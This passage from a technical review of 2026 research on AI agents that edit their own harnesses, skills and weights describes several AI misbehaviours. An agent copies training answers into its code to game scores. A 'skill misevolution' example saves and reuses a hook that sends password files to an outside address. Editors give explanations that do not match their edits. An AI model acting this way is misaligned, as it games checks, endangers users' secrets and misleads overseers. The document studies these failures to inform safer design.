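A system can also budget edits without listing the allowed operations. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) lets an agent make any change to its own harness code, including its prompt, but limits how many lines it can add. The limit falls from 500 lines to 100 over five rounds. Deletions don't count toward it, and changing a line counts as adding one. Software enforces the limit by counting the lines and rejecting any version that exceeds it. The software also checks that the new harness can complete a run, but not whether it scores higher than the old one.

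Xu introduced the limit because of problems in earlier runs without one. In one run, the harness grew from 49 lines to 1,210 in five rounds, and the fourth round still added 232. The code also accumulated rules that applied only to individual tasks. In an early run on GAIA2, the agent copied the text and reference answers of training tasks into its code. Success on the training tasks rose from 31.7% to 55.0%, but success on new tasks rose only from 44% to 47%. The editor in that run received 12 task runs at a time. When it received 24, it learned more general lessons, such as how to format replies, and success on new tasks reached 54%.

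We can't tell how much the limit helped, because the earlier runs used a higher reasoning setting and Xu did not repeat the later ones without the limit. In the run whose line counts Xu gives, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model from the earlier runs, added 262 lines when it could have added 500, then 91 when it could have added 441. The limit therefore can't have blocked any of the model's edits in that run, although knowing about it may have encouraged smaller ones.

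The same experiments show that small edits can do a lot of damage. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, added code that deleted old parts of the conversation when it grew too long. Over the next three rounds, which added only 28, 17 and 22 lines, Luna cut the history that the agent kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The agent was taking longer because it was losing information it needed, but Luna blamed useless repetition and made the code delete even more. In 89 of 100 test runs on GAIA2, the harness deleted the user's request. Average task success across five benchmarks ended at 37.2%, below the 46.5% of the original 49-line harness.

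GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote a harmful rule that was well within its limit. In one training task, the agent asked the user a question, got no reply and then placed an order it could not cancel. The editor responded with a rule that ended the task once the agent had sent a message. This might have prevented the unwanted order, but some tasks require more work after a message. In one category of such tasks, the agent solved eight of 20 test tasks before the edit and none after it. Xu had included some old tasks in the last training batch to catch regressions, but none came from that category.

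### EnactOpt: six operators that exist only in the prompt

*EnactOpt* (Feng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is for agents that control robots or characters in simulated environments. An editor can change the agent's skills and the code that selects what information the model sees. The editor's prompt lists six operators: add, revise, delete, move, split and merge. For each edit, the editor is instructed to name the operator, the part to change, the supporting evidence, the intended effect and the behaviour to preserve.

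This resembles SkillOpt's vocabulary, but the editor returns complete new files instead of separate edits. Feng and colleagues state that preserving untouched text is "requested rather than programmatically enforced". The editor could report adding one paragraph but also remove a warning elsewhere in the file. Software checks that the new harness runs, and the system then keeps the versions that score best on 30 validation tasks. Neither check would detect the missing warning unless its absence affected one of those tasks.

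Such losses are a realistic concern. In Davineni's experiments with configuration files, a small model that rewrote whole files almost always made unintended changes, and EnactOpt's editor, GPT-5.4 mini, is also a small model. Engineers could prevent many of these changes by comparing the old and new files and rejecting any change outside the parts the editor named.

The systems covered so far in this section apply their restrictions in quite different ways.

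| System | Restriction | How the system applies it |
|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | An edit changes only the passage it quotes | Software makes the edit |
| Xu's agents | An edit adds no more than a set number of lines | Software counts the lines |
| Sports Agent | A rule contains only certain kinds of content | A separate language model judges the text |
| EnactOpt | An edit uses one of six operators and preserves the rest | The prompt asks the editor to comply |

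A request in the prompt can still improve the results. Feng and colleagues tested agents on VLABench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, under conditions like those in training and under changed conditions, such as less direct instructions. The initial harness succeeded on 58.3% of tasks under the familiar conditions and 43.5% under the changed ones. With the full prompt, EnactOpt raised these figures to 63.8% and 55.7%. Without the instructions about operators, they were 56.3% and 41.0%, both lower than for the initial harness. The removed instructions probably also covered evidence and behaviour to preserve, so the six operators may not account for the whole difference.

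These results measure task success. They suggest an editor works better when it is prompted to plan separate, justified changes, even if no software enforces the plan. For safety, a request is much weaker than an enforced restriction, because the most important cases are those where the editor doesn't comply. Feng and colleagues say their simulated tests do not establish safe operation on physical robots.

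### How a well-formed edit can make an agent less safe

An instruction to send passwords to an outside address would pass as a valid SkillOpt edit if the editor appended it in the right format. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, measured how often self-improving agents save such unsafe instructions and later act on them. Earlier research had found that agents' safety can drift as they adapt. This study follows individual skills from the task that produced them to later tasks that use them.

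In their example, a user asks a coding agent to write a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer takes certain actions in a project. The script sends the project's local environment files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address. The user asks the agent to save this as the standard procedure, and the agent records it as a skill. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard hooks in a new copy of the project. The agent loads the skill and writes another script that sends the files out. Without the skill, it handles the same request safely. Mao and colleagues call this skill misevolution.

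For this to happen, the agent must write an unsafe procedure into a skill, then retrieve that skill in a later task and follow it. To observe each step separately, the researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. The tasks come in groups of three, alternating between malicious requests and related harmless ones, and the last three are harmless tasks in a new session. After each task, the software deletes everything except the skills. The researchers had checked that an agent without the saved skills did the harmless tasks safely, so any added harm at the end should come from the skills.

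They tested four agents with several methods of improving skills, in 21 combinations. All 21 produced unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. SkillOpt was one of the methods, so its exact operations and acceptance check did not prevent unsafe skills. The check tests whether the agent's score rises, and an unsafe procedure can raise the score by completing the task. Prompt patches can also exploit a faulty score, a problem that a later section covers in discussing PROCTOR.

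Task success was a poor guide to safety. Learning improved performance on the harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and made the agents more likely to carry out the malicious ones in 17. An operator who chose a method by its success on ordinary work could therefore have made the agent more dangerous.

These figures don't estimate how often skills go wrong in normal use. An attacker wrote nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence, using patterns the researchers had chosen because they reliably produced unsafe skills or behaviour in trials. All the agents also used the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7. But the unsafe pairs of updates in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* came from ordinary self-improvement, without an attacker.

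One of the three patterns would be particularly hard for a typed vocabulary to catch. The agent learns a procedure that collects data, processes it and sends it somewhere, and a later task needs only part of that procedure. Each step may be legitimate in some setting, so a reviewer who reads only the wording could approve the skill. Sports Agent's requirement for several supporting cases would help against a single malicious request, but an attacker can supply those cases by repeating the request.

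### Edits that can only delete or narrow

Mao and colleagues also tested SafeEvolve, a safeguard that uses a very small edit vocabulary to make skills safer. (It is unrelated to another 2026 system called SafeEvolve, which updates a model and its harness together.) The agent's usual method first writes a skill. The critic, a language model, then gives the skill a risk score and marks the unsafe passages. A second component may delete those passages or narrow a rule that is too general, but it may not add text. SafeEvolve keeps the repaired skill only if it still loads and the critic gives it a lower risk score than before.

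The safeguard still applies once a skill is in use. When a task needs a skill, SafeEvolve ranks candidates by their estimated usefulness minus their risk. If a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve records a mark against every skill the agent retrieved for that task, and it retires skills with too many marks.

In tests with OpenClaw, one of the four agents, SafeEvolve cut the share of new-session tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill from 35.3% to 8.7%. The rate of harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, while success on harmless tasks during learning changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. This is some of the most direct evidence that restricted edits can be part of an effective safety measure. But the figures reflect the whole safeguard, including the ranking and retirement of skills, so deletion alone may account for only part of the improvement.

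Deletion resembles ANNEAL's operation for adding a precondition, but it isn't guaranteed to only restrict the agent. For example, deleting "never" from "never refund an order twice" reverses the rule. A program can confirm that an edit only deletes text, but not that the remaining text is safer, so SafeEvolve still relies on the critic's judgement. If no repair lowers the risk score, the original skill enters the library with the critic's findings attached, and later safeguards must handle it.

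Deletion can also remove steps that later tasks need, and SafeEvolve lowered success on harmless tasks in the new session. A second version, SafeEvolve-UP, therefore tests each repaired skill on a small set of harmless tasks before accepting it. Its success rate in the new session stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the unprotected agent's, and it reduced harm by 16.0 points, compared with 17.3 for the original version.

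## Does the diagnosis steer the edit? Evidence from public logs and controlled studies

In HarnessFix and Sports Agent, the diagnosis determines which edits the editor may make. This helps only if the diagnosis identifies the right part of the system and the edit follows the diagnosis. A rising score proves neither, because random changes could also improve an agent if an acceptance check kept only those that raised the score. Several 2026 studies examine the link between failures and edits more directly, but they measure task success, not safety.

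### How to measure whether an edit follows its failure

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* defines directedness as how much more often edits repair the failure that prompted them than the agent's other failures. For a single edit,

directedness = (1 if the new agent succeeds on the failure the editor saw, otherwise 0) − (share of the other failures that the new agent repairs)

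Suppose the invented refund agent fails on 21 tickets and the editor sees one of them. If the revised agent handles that ticket and four of the other 20, the edit scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the revised agent handles the same four but not the ticket the editor saw, the edit scores 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. An editor's overall score is its average over many edits.

The comparison is fair only if the editor receives a randomly chosen failure. An editor that received mostly easy failures would repair them more often simply because they were easy. With random selection, an edit that ignores the chosen failure is no more likely to repair that failure than any other failure. The idea comes from the biologists Luria and Delbrück, who asked in 1943 whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or whether the virus only selects existing mutants.

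Directedness is different from usefulness. An edit that repairs every failure has a directedness of zero, and an edit can repair its target while breaking ten other tasks. The study therefore also reports the net change in score, which is failures repaired minus correct answers broken, all divided by the number of tasks.

### Six public runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine suits this test because its software usually picks the failure at random and its logs are public. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* analyses three versions on both SWE-bench and Polyglot: the full system, the version in which the original agent makes every edit, and the version that keeps only the latest working agent. In 145 cases, an edit prompted by a task produced a working agent that then attempted the same task.

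Only 12 of the 145 edits repaired the failure that prompted them. If the choice of failure had made no difference, the expected number would have been 16.4. The repair rate was 8.3% for the failures the editor saw and 11.6% for the others, a gap that chance could explain. In the full system's SWE-bench run, none of the 23 edits repaired the failure that prompted it.

The main statistical test can be pictured as a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds, that edits favour their targets. Ending with $20 would count as evidence at the usual 5% level, but the gambler ended with 15 cents. A related test would have detected an eight-percentage-point advantage 89% of the time, so a large effect is unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. The edits also didn't favour the target's programming language or software project.

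The system's design may explain this result. The diagnosing model reads the failure but has to propose a general improvement, and the coding agent that implements it never sees the failure. Early in one run, three failures from two software projects led to the same proposal to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting a whole file. Such an edit can be useful without targeting any of the three failures.

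Selection could account for the system's rising scores even if the edits were undirected. A typical edit in the full SWE-bench run repaired about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. The researcher simulated the run using edits whose effects averaged zero but varied as much as those of the real edits. In the median simulation, the best agent scored 51%, compared with 50% in the real run, although the middle 90% of simulations ranged from 37% to 65%. Because the simulation took its settings from the same logs, it shows only that selection among undirected edits could have produced the rise.

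The logs also suggest that the system did better when agents edited themselves because self-editing gave the search more working candidates. On SWE-bench, the share of attempts that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. When the original agent made every edit, that share fell from 42% to 23%. There is no sign that self-editing made the edits better targeted.

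Sometimes the software assigned a goal that people had written, such as reducing the number of tasks that ended with an empty patch. All the well-tested agents that came from that goal reduced the problem. But the benefit could not be distinguished from chance when counting every attempt, including those that produced a broken agent.

### Editors that see the failure and the correct answer

The controlled experiments in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* give the editor much more direct evidence. In one, the small open model Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions by following a short set of written instructions. It then received one randomly chosen failure, with its response and the correct answer, and wrote a diagnosis and a new set of instructions. Half of the experiment began with sound instructions, and the other half with instructions that contained three wrong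 rules, such as rounding arithmetic results to the nearest ten.

| Starting instructions | Repaired the failure shown | Repaired other failures | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 51.9% | 27.4% | −19.0 points |
| With wrong rules | 60.7% | 24.4% | +5.4 points |

The edits were clearly directed in both cases, but they made the agent with sound instructions much worse. Many revisions changed a line that kept answers short and set their format. More than half of the newly wrong answers were cut off, in the wrong format, or missing a final answer line. More lenient scoring recovered only about half of the loss.

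In a follow-up, the researcher put that line outside the editable text, and edits to sound instructions then lowered the score by at most one point on average. The two experiments differ in other ways, but this is good evidence for restricting which text an editor may change.

Some diagnoses identified the right rule but misunderstood it. One wrong rule required counts to be written in words, so the agent answered "five" where the benchmark expected "5". In six of the 12 cases with this fault, the editor concluded that the agent had failed to follow the rule, when it had followed it exactly. None of the 12 edits fixed the problem, and two made the rule firmer. Identifying the correct failure layer is therefore not enough if the editor misunderstands the cause. The editor did far better with the rounding rule, correctly diagnosing and repairing five of six failures.

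The follow-up added a second small model, Phi-4-mini, and scored the agents on 240 questions withheld from every editor. It kept the target failure the same and varied the feedback given to the editor. Qwen repaired the target 20 percentage points more often when given that failure than when given a similar one from the same category. For Phi the difference was 6.7 points, which could be chance. Feedback can therefore steer an edit, but its effect depends on the model.

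The researcher also compared rewriting all the instructions with editing only one of seven modules. With the one-module limit, the share of correct answers that became wrong fell by 0.6 points for Qwen but rose by 2.4 points for Phi, so narrowing the edit did not reliably preserve more correct answers.

Restricting the edit to the right module mattered more. In some trials, the failure shown to Qwen was unrelated to the rounding rule. Qwen still repaired 65% of the test failures caused by that rule when it could edit only the arithmetic module, compared with 8% when it could rewrite everything. The researcher knew the target when choosing the module, so this result measures the value of a correct diagnosis, which a real system would have to produce itself.

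### When a wrong diagnosis locks out the repair

If a vocabulary allows edits only to the diagnosed layer, a wrong diagnosis makes the correct repair impossible. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* comes close to testing this directly. In one condition, the editor could change only one module, chosen at random from all except the one for the failed question's category. The figures are average changes in percentage points on unseen questions.

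| What the editor could change | Qwen | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| All modules | +1.2 | +2.4 |
| The module for the failed question's category | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| One module that the editor chose | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| A random other module | +1.0 | +1.5 |

Qwen chose the module for the question's category in 63% of cases and Phi in 66%. Qwen gained from being restricted to one module despite its errors, while none of Phi's differences was distinguishable from chance. Repeated editing also reduced the difference between Qwen's restricted and unrestricted versions. After eight rounds that began with the wrong rounding rule, the one-module version had gained 13.3 points and the unrestricted version 14.5.

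Evidence from stronger models is less encouraging. *Towards Direct Evaluation of Harness Optimizers via Priority Ranking* (2026) asked twelve combinations of editor software and language model which of four harness components to update first: prompt, tools, memory or workflow. To find the best component in each of 182 harnesses, the researchers had three coding agents edit every component and measured how the success rate of the agent using the harness changed. On average, the editors ranked the best component first 22% to 31% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

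In the same study, models repaired more harnesses when told which component was faulty. On 100 harnesses with known flaws, Gemini 3 Pro repaired 5% without this hint and 56% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 11% to 45%, and GPT-5.5 from 18% to 35%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when a restriction is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the diagnosis names the right component, and suppose that editing the wrong one never repairs the flaw. Restricting the editor then increases repairs only if

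p × (repair rate with the right component known) > (repair rate with no restriction)

Restricting edits to the diagnosed component would help only if the diagnosis were right more than 9% of the time for Gemini, 24% for Claude and 51% for GPT-5.5. In the ranking test, these editors were right 29%, 29% and 22% of the time, so a restriction would help Gemini, make little difference to Claude and hurt GPT-5.5. This estimate is crude because the component most worth updating may not be the one with the flaw, and a hint still allows other edits. HarnessFix's diagnoses agreed with human labels far more often, which may be why its restrictions could help.

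Lock-out is less serious if errors are independent. An editor that picks the right module 63% of the time would miss it three times in a row only about 5% of the time. But some errors repeat. Each of the 12 edits prompted by the rule about writing counts in words started from a single failure, and none fixed the rule. Allowing edits to only one layer would also have blocked part of the repair for HarnessFix's missing payment requests.

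Tying edits to the diagnosis makes the system less safe than it seems to. Different diagnoses make different layers editable, so over many rounds the editor may eventually reach every configuration the full vocabulary allows, which for the refund agent is all 73,728. An editor that writes its own diagnosis also chooses which layer it can edit. If it attributes a refused payment to an overly strict approval rule, it can then edit that rule. Permissions therefore need a restriction that applies regardless of the diagnosis.

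### AdaMAST: failure categories drawn from an agent's own logs

Better diagnoses would reduce lock-out. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaMAST, which uses language models to turn an agent system's logs into a list of named failure categories. AdaMAST groups the categories by where the repair belongs: the harness, a particular agent's role, or knowledge of the subject. Before anyone uses the list, four language models label fresh logs with it, and AdaMAST revises the categories if the labels don't agree well enough.

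The researchers then compared two versions of a search that rewrites a team of agents, with GPT-5.4 mini as the editor in both. In one, the editor received free-form reflection. In the other, it received the categories that applied to the team's failures, quotations from the logs, and patterns that recurred across problems.

| Benchmark | Problems | Search runs | Free-form reflection | AdaMAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
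| Frontier-CS (programming) | 132 | 1 | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 655 | 1 | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (science) | 40 | 2 | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| TheoremQA (mathematics) | 30 | 4 | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| DROP (reasoning about text) | 30 | 5 | 88.2% | 91.7% |

AdaMAST's version did better on all five benchmarks, but the two largest comparisons each used a single search, and the others used few problems. AdaMAST's diagnosis also contained more information than the free-form reflection. On OlympiadBench, the diagnosis quoted the logs, while the reflection covered only the previous candidate's score.

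A smaller experiment tested whether presenting the evidence as categories made a difference. Cemri and colleagues gave the editor the same material on TheoremQA as named categories, a prose summary or raw excerpts. Average scores were 56.7%, 61.1% and 56.7%, respectively, and the differences were within the variation between runs. The researchers conclude that the list is valuable because of its reuse, not its format. Meta-Harness also found a large benefit from giving the editor full logs, so AdaMAST's gains may come mostly from better evidence.

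AdaMAST also doesn't restrict the edit. Before each of two improvements on OlympiadBench, the diagnosis included categories from all three groups, and the resulting edits changed several parts of the system at once. One edit added a final-answer check, a tournament between solvers and a reminder about edge cases. A rule that allowed changes to only one layer could have blocked much of this edit. The gain was only two more correct answers on a set of 20 problems.

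A list of failure categories can even make a diagnosis worse. In another test, models had to predict whether a run had succeeded. On TheoremQA, requiring them to check every category lowered their accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points, because they found real flaws in successful runs and predicted failure. A system that must blame some layer for every poor-looking run could make needless edits for the same reason.

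### DAAF: predicting what each edit will do

A system can avoid some needless edits if it has the option of changing nothing. *DAAF* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent system with this option. The system chooses from a list of replacements that engineers have prepared and checked, rather than writing its own edits.

The experiments used a customer-service agent on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark that HarnessX used. The five possible edits replaced a support manual with a workflow, added guidance to a policy document, added fixed text to either of two prompts, or switched off parallel tool calls. Each edit is present or absent, so the agent has only 2^5 = 32 possible configurations, and engineers could run safety tests on all of them.

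To learn what the edits do, the researchers applied them one after another in random orders on 220 training tasks, which took 5,280 runs. They defined the effect of an edit as

average over orders of [success with the earlier edits and this one − success with the earlier edits alone]

A trained model predicts this effect from the log of a new run and the description of the edit, without further test runs. A separate detector first estimates whether the run failed. If it finds little evidence of failure, the system makes no change. If the run seems to have failed but no edit has enough predicted benefit, the system leaves the case unresolved. Otherwise it picks the edit with the largest predicted benefit.

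Yuan and colleagues tested the system on 114 new tasks, of which the original agent had failed 83.

| Method | Chose an edit known to help | Failures repaired | Successes broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 37.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Language model reads the log and chooses | 41.0% | 35.7% | 19.4% |
| DAAF | 80.7% | 62.7% | 3.2% |

The language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was barely better than chance at choosing an edit. Rerunning the unchanged agent repaired 12.0% of the failures. When the researchers removed the training on edit effects but kept the detector, the system repaired only 4.4%, so detecting failure was of little use without evidence about which edit would help.

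A random choice may be too weak a baseline. Four of the five edits almost never changed the result when applied alone, so a rule that always made the fifth would be a harder test of whether DAAF's diagnosis adds anything. The training runs also came from the same kind of task as the test, and a new vocabulary would need new training runs.

The effects depended heavily on which other edits were already in place. An edit changed the outcome in 11.4% of trials when applied alone and in 31.0% when combined with others. Testing the edits alone would have missed 456 of the 515 task-and-edit pairs that had some effect. For 472 of 1,100 pairs, the direction of the effect differed between orders, such as when an edit helped in one order and harmed or did nothing in another. Some of these differences may be chance, because the researchers ran each order only twice. Still, the best layer to open for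 a given failure can depend on earlier edits, so a fixed table that maps failures to layers may become wrong as the agent changes.

### Regimes: one place to edit for each type of failure

In *Regimes*, Nakajima (2026) built such a table for an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. The agent ranks passages from the history, fits the best ones into a limited space and gives them to a language model.

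| Diagnosis | What the editor may change |
|---|---|
| The right passage ranked well but did not reach the model | The ranking or arrangement of passages |
| The model had the right passage but answered wrongly | The model's reading instructions |
| The right passage never ranked high enough | Nothing |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the edits. Software first tested each edit on 50 questions, where it had to reduce the target type of failure without lowering overall accuracy. Software then tested the edit on 100 other questions and kept it only if accuracy did not fall. In five trials with different questions, accuracy on those 100 rose by 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 percentage points. The system accepted six edits in the trial that gained one point, which shows that a lenient check can let through edits that help little.

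Edits to the reading instructions produced most of the gains, while the checks rejected 12 of 13 edits to the ranking. This fits the table, because the most common problem was that the model had the right passage but misused it. Nakajima points out that edits to the ranking may simply be harder to write. He did not compare the system with one whose editor was given the same failures without labels or limits, and he calls the benefit of routing the main open question.

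The diagnosis also used the benchmark's record of where the right passages were, which a deployed agent would not have. The results therefore show what routing might do with unusually reliable information about the failure.

An error in the table can prevent a repair even when every diagnosis is right. During development, an outdated setting marked the most common failure as impossible to repair, so the system never tried to edit the reading instructions. After Nakajima fixed this, a second fault made the evaluation ignore those edits, so each one appeared useless. The software passed its automated tests throughout. Without a close look at the code, the results would have suggested that editing the instructions didn't work.

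Coarse categories also caused errors within the edits. One accepted instruction told the model to use the latest value on questions that the benchmark labels "knowledge update". One such question asked how many times the user had worn a pair of shoes, which required adding up several occasions. The agent had answered it correctly before the edit but got it wrong afterward.

### Why the results differ

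These findings are compatible, because the editors saw different evidence and the researchers measured different things.

| Evidence | What the editor worked from | Did the diagnosis limit the edit? | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine logs | A general proposal based on one failure | No | Repair of that failure compared with others |
| Experiments with written instructions | A failed question and its correct answer | Only in the one-module versions | Repair of the failure, and score on new questions |
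| AdaMAST | Named categories and quotations from the logs | No | Final benchmark score |
| DAAF | The log and five prepared edits | No | Share of failures repaired |
| Regimes | Examples of one type of failure | Yes | Accuracy on held-out questions |

The Darwin Gödel Machine turns each failure into a general proposal, so the lack of directedness there doesn't imply that editors ignore evidence they see directly. Qwen clearly used the evidence it saw. AdaMAST's gains don't imply directedness, because its diagnoses combine many failures and repairing a shared cause helps all of them.

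Another experiment in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* supports this explanation. An agent answered questions about a shop's database using small helper programs with planted bugs. Showing the editor another failure of the same kind worked as well as showing it the target failure, because the two usually had the same cause. Showing it a failure of a different kind was much less useful. Directedness therefore disappeared when measured against similar failures, even though the feedback mattered. Grouping similar failures, as AdaMAST and HarnessFix do, should lose little when the failures share a cause.

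The accuracy figures also use different standards. HarnessFix compares its diagnoses with human judgement, whereas the ranking study and DAAF compare choices with what happened when someone made the edit. By the second standard, recent language models without special training chose little better than chance. This is a serious problem for any vocabulary that lets such a model open a single layer.

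A safer design for task success would try edits in the diagnosed layer first and open other layers if none passes the acceptance check. HarnessFix already allows supporting operators from other layers, and Regimes moves on to another type of failure after several rejected edits. Neither approach requires opening the permissions layer, which engineers can keep closed throughout.

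## Self-WSP: how a model chooses from a list of permitted weight changes

A person can usually read an edit to a prompt or a tool and guess what it will do. An edit to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is much harder to interpret, even when it is short and typed. In weight-space programming, or WSP, a language model reads a network's weights and changes them directly, without the usual training. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes an early success in which a large model changed 0.016% of the weights of a small one, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

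In *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the small model edits itself by choosing from a fixed list of operations. Like most work on the technique, the paper's experiments measure accuracy on mathematics questions, not safety.

### 318 tensors and seven operations

The editor sees a catalogue of 318 tensors, which are named arrays of weights, from the model's 24 layers. It picks one or two, and software shows it their sizes, some statistics and up to 64 sample values. It also sees recent results on practice questions. The editor then selects a block of consecutive entries, rows or columns and applies one of seven operations:

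- set the block to zero
- multiply it by a number
- add a number to it
- fill it with a number
- redraw it at random, using the tensor's mean and standard deviation
- remove a direction, which subtracts from each selected column the part that lies along a column the editor names
- replace it with the result of a short mathematical expression

A proposal contains one or two such edits. A grammar forces the model's output into the right format, and software discards any edit that repeats an earlier one, changes nothing or only rescales a whole tensor. The catalogue leaves out the embeddings, the output layer and the final normalisation.

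This list restricts each edit but hardly restricts where a sequence of edits can lead. Each operation takes a value between −10 and 10, and at most 8 million weights, about 1% of the total, may differ from the original model. Within those bounds, an editor could fill one entry at a time and reach almost any combination of values. There are too many combinations to test them all, whereas someone could test all 73,728 of the refund agent's configurations. The operations also lack the obvious inverses that make other typed edits easy to undo. For example, zeroing a block destroys its old values, so rollback requires a saved copy.

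Software applies each valid edit to a copy of the model and tests it on two separate batches of practice questions. It keeps the edit only if

gain on batch 1 + gain on batch 2 ≥ required gain, and neither batch gets worse

The edited model then answers the next questions and proposes the next edit. Ling and colleagues ran this loop with two versions of the interface.

| | Shuffled catalogue | Ordered catalogue |
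|---|---|---|
| Order of the tensors | Random | By layer, then by name |
| What the editor picks first | A tensor | A layer |
| Practice questions per batch | 32 | 128 |
| Required gain in correct answers | 1 | 3 |

Even the stricter rule requires only three more correct answers out of 256, or 1.2 percentage points. When the unedited model answered 128 questions again with a different random seed, its score changed by a few points, so an edit could pass by luck. With the shuffled catalogue, accuracy on separate validation questions fell in more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit.

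### Edits from the top of the list

When the catalogue was ordered by layer, 62% of valid edits fell in layer 0, the first layer, compared with 2.9% when it was shuffled. Layer 0 contains 4.4% of the tensors. The preference for layer 0 was already present in the first proposal of each round, before the editor had seen the result of any edit in that round.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the ordered version also made the editor choose a layer number first. The model may favour the number 0 as much as the top of a list. Ling and colleagues have not yet tested this by reversing the catalogue. Either explanation would mean the choice depended more on how the software presented the options than on evidence about the failure.

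The editor used little of the vocabulary. It almost always multiplied or shifted a block of numbers, and it never removed a direction or wrote an expression, the only two operations that can express structured changes. Between 9% and 28% of the values in its valid edits were copies of a statistic it had just read. Despite the grammar, 69% of its 11,580 proposals were invalid, and software kept only 12% of the valid edits.

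The editor showed little understanding of its most successful single proposal. It chose layer 0, read the first two tensors there, multiplied part of the first by −1.979 (the mean of the second), and added the same number to the second. The second tensor, A_log, controls how quickly that layer forgets earlier text. The editor explained that someone had multiplied the weights by this number by mistake and that the edit would undo it. But undoing a multiplication requires division, so the edit applied the scaling it was supposed to remove. Correct answers still rose from 12 to 78 on one practice batch and from 20 to 87 on the other.

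Another accepted edit came with the explanation "The cost of one chair is $11", which the editor had copied from an answer to a practice question. A reviewer can still use the typed record to see exactly which numbers changed, but the explanation is useless for judging why they changed or what else might change.

### Held-out results and random search

Ling and colleagues chose the runs with the best validation scores and tested them on questions not used in the search. GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

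| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 12% | about 7% |
| Best run, shuffled catalogue | 31.9% | 17.3–17.7% |
| Best run, ordered catalogue | 61.0% | 24.2% |
| Best run, shuffled and then ordered | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| Random search, shuffled version's rules | 32.8% | no improvement |

These figures are the best of many runs. Ordinary runs with the ordered catalogue, which the researchers had picked in advance, gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

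The random search replaced the editor with software that chose tensors, blocks and values at random. It used every operation except the mathematical expression, with the same acceptance check and the same number of valid edits. On GSM8K it did as well as the model. On MATH-500 it needed about 70% more edits to find an improvement, to 13.6%, so the model's choices had some value there. Nobody has yet run random search with the ordered catalogue's larger batches and stricter rule, so the scores of 61.0% and 62.2% have no proper baseline. Part of the gain over the shuffled version may come from better testing.

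Random edits can work because the original model has an unusually simple fault. It often repeats itself until it runs out of space, and it fails to finish about 90% of its answers. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) found that every MATH-500 answer the model did finish was correct, so anything that stops the repetition can raise the score sharply. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) reports that follow-up analyses traced the large model's earlier success to the same cause. These gains may not carry over to a model with deeper faults.

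The editor's instructions also forbid edits that make the model skip its reasoning or end it immediately on every question. The operations can't enforce this rule, because no property of a block of numbers shows whether changing it will have that effect.

### Free programs instead of a list

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, a Python session instead of a list of permitted changes. The model could write code to change most of its weights, run itself on practice problems and examine its internal activity. Software blocked the usual training methods and protected the same three parts that Self-WSP's list leaves out. The software also rejected edits that only rescale a whole tensor, because these would act like changing how random the model's answers are.

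In the main experiment, software tested each finished edit on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five of eight sessions and submitted an edit in three. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 held-out problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another raised it by 4.0 points, and the third's gain was indistinguishable from zero. Every session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on each other. The rise in gains over the sessions could therefore be chance, although Fan and colleagues describe it as the model getting steadily better.

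The check on reserved problems poorly predicted how much an edit would help. The best edit and the one with no clear effect both gained 2.5 points on it. The check had a lower limit on answer length than the final test, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

The best edit simply added 0.5 to one set of biases in each of 48 layers. Self-WSP's list includes adding a number, but a proposal can contain only two edits, so the same change would take 24 proposals. Each would have to pass the acceptance check separately, and changing two layers at a time might not help enough to pass. The edit that gained 4.0 points removed a direction that the model had measured in its own activity, whereas Self-WSP's editor can remove only a direction that already appears as a column of the matrix. A longer list would not solve these problems, which require larger proposals and better information respectively.

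The model also made excessive edits when it was free to choose them. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, which reduced a copy of the model to 0% accuracy. The undamaged model correctly identified the faulty matrix, but its repair also limited extreme values in 19 other matrices. The full repair restored accuracy to 33.0%, while changing only the faulty matrix restored it to 55.0%, close to the original 58.5%. Restricting the repair to the matrix diagnosed as faulty would have helped here because the diagnosis was correct.

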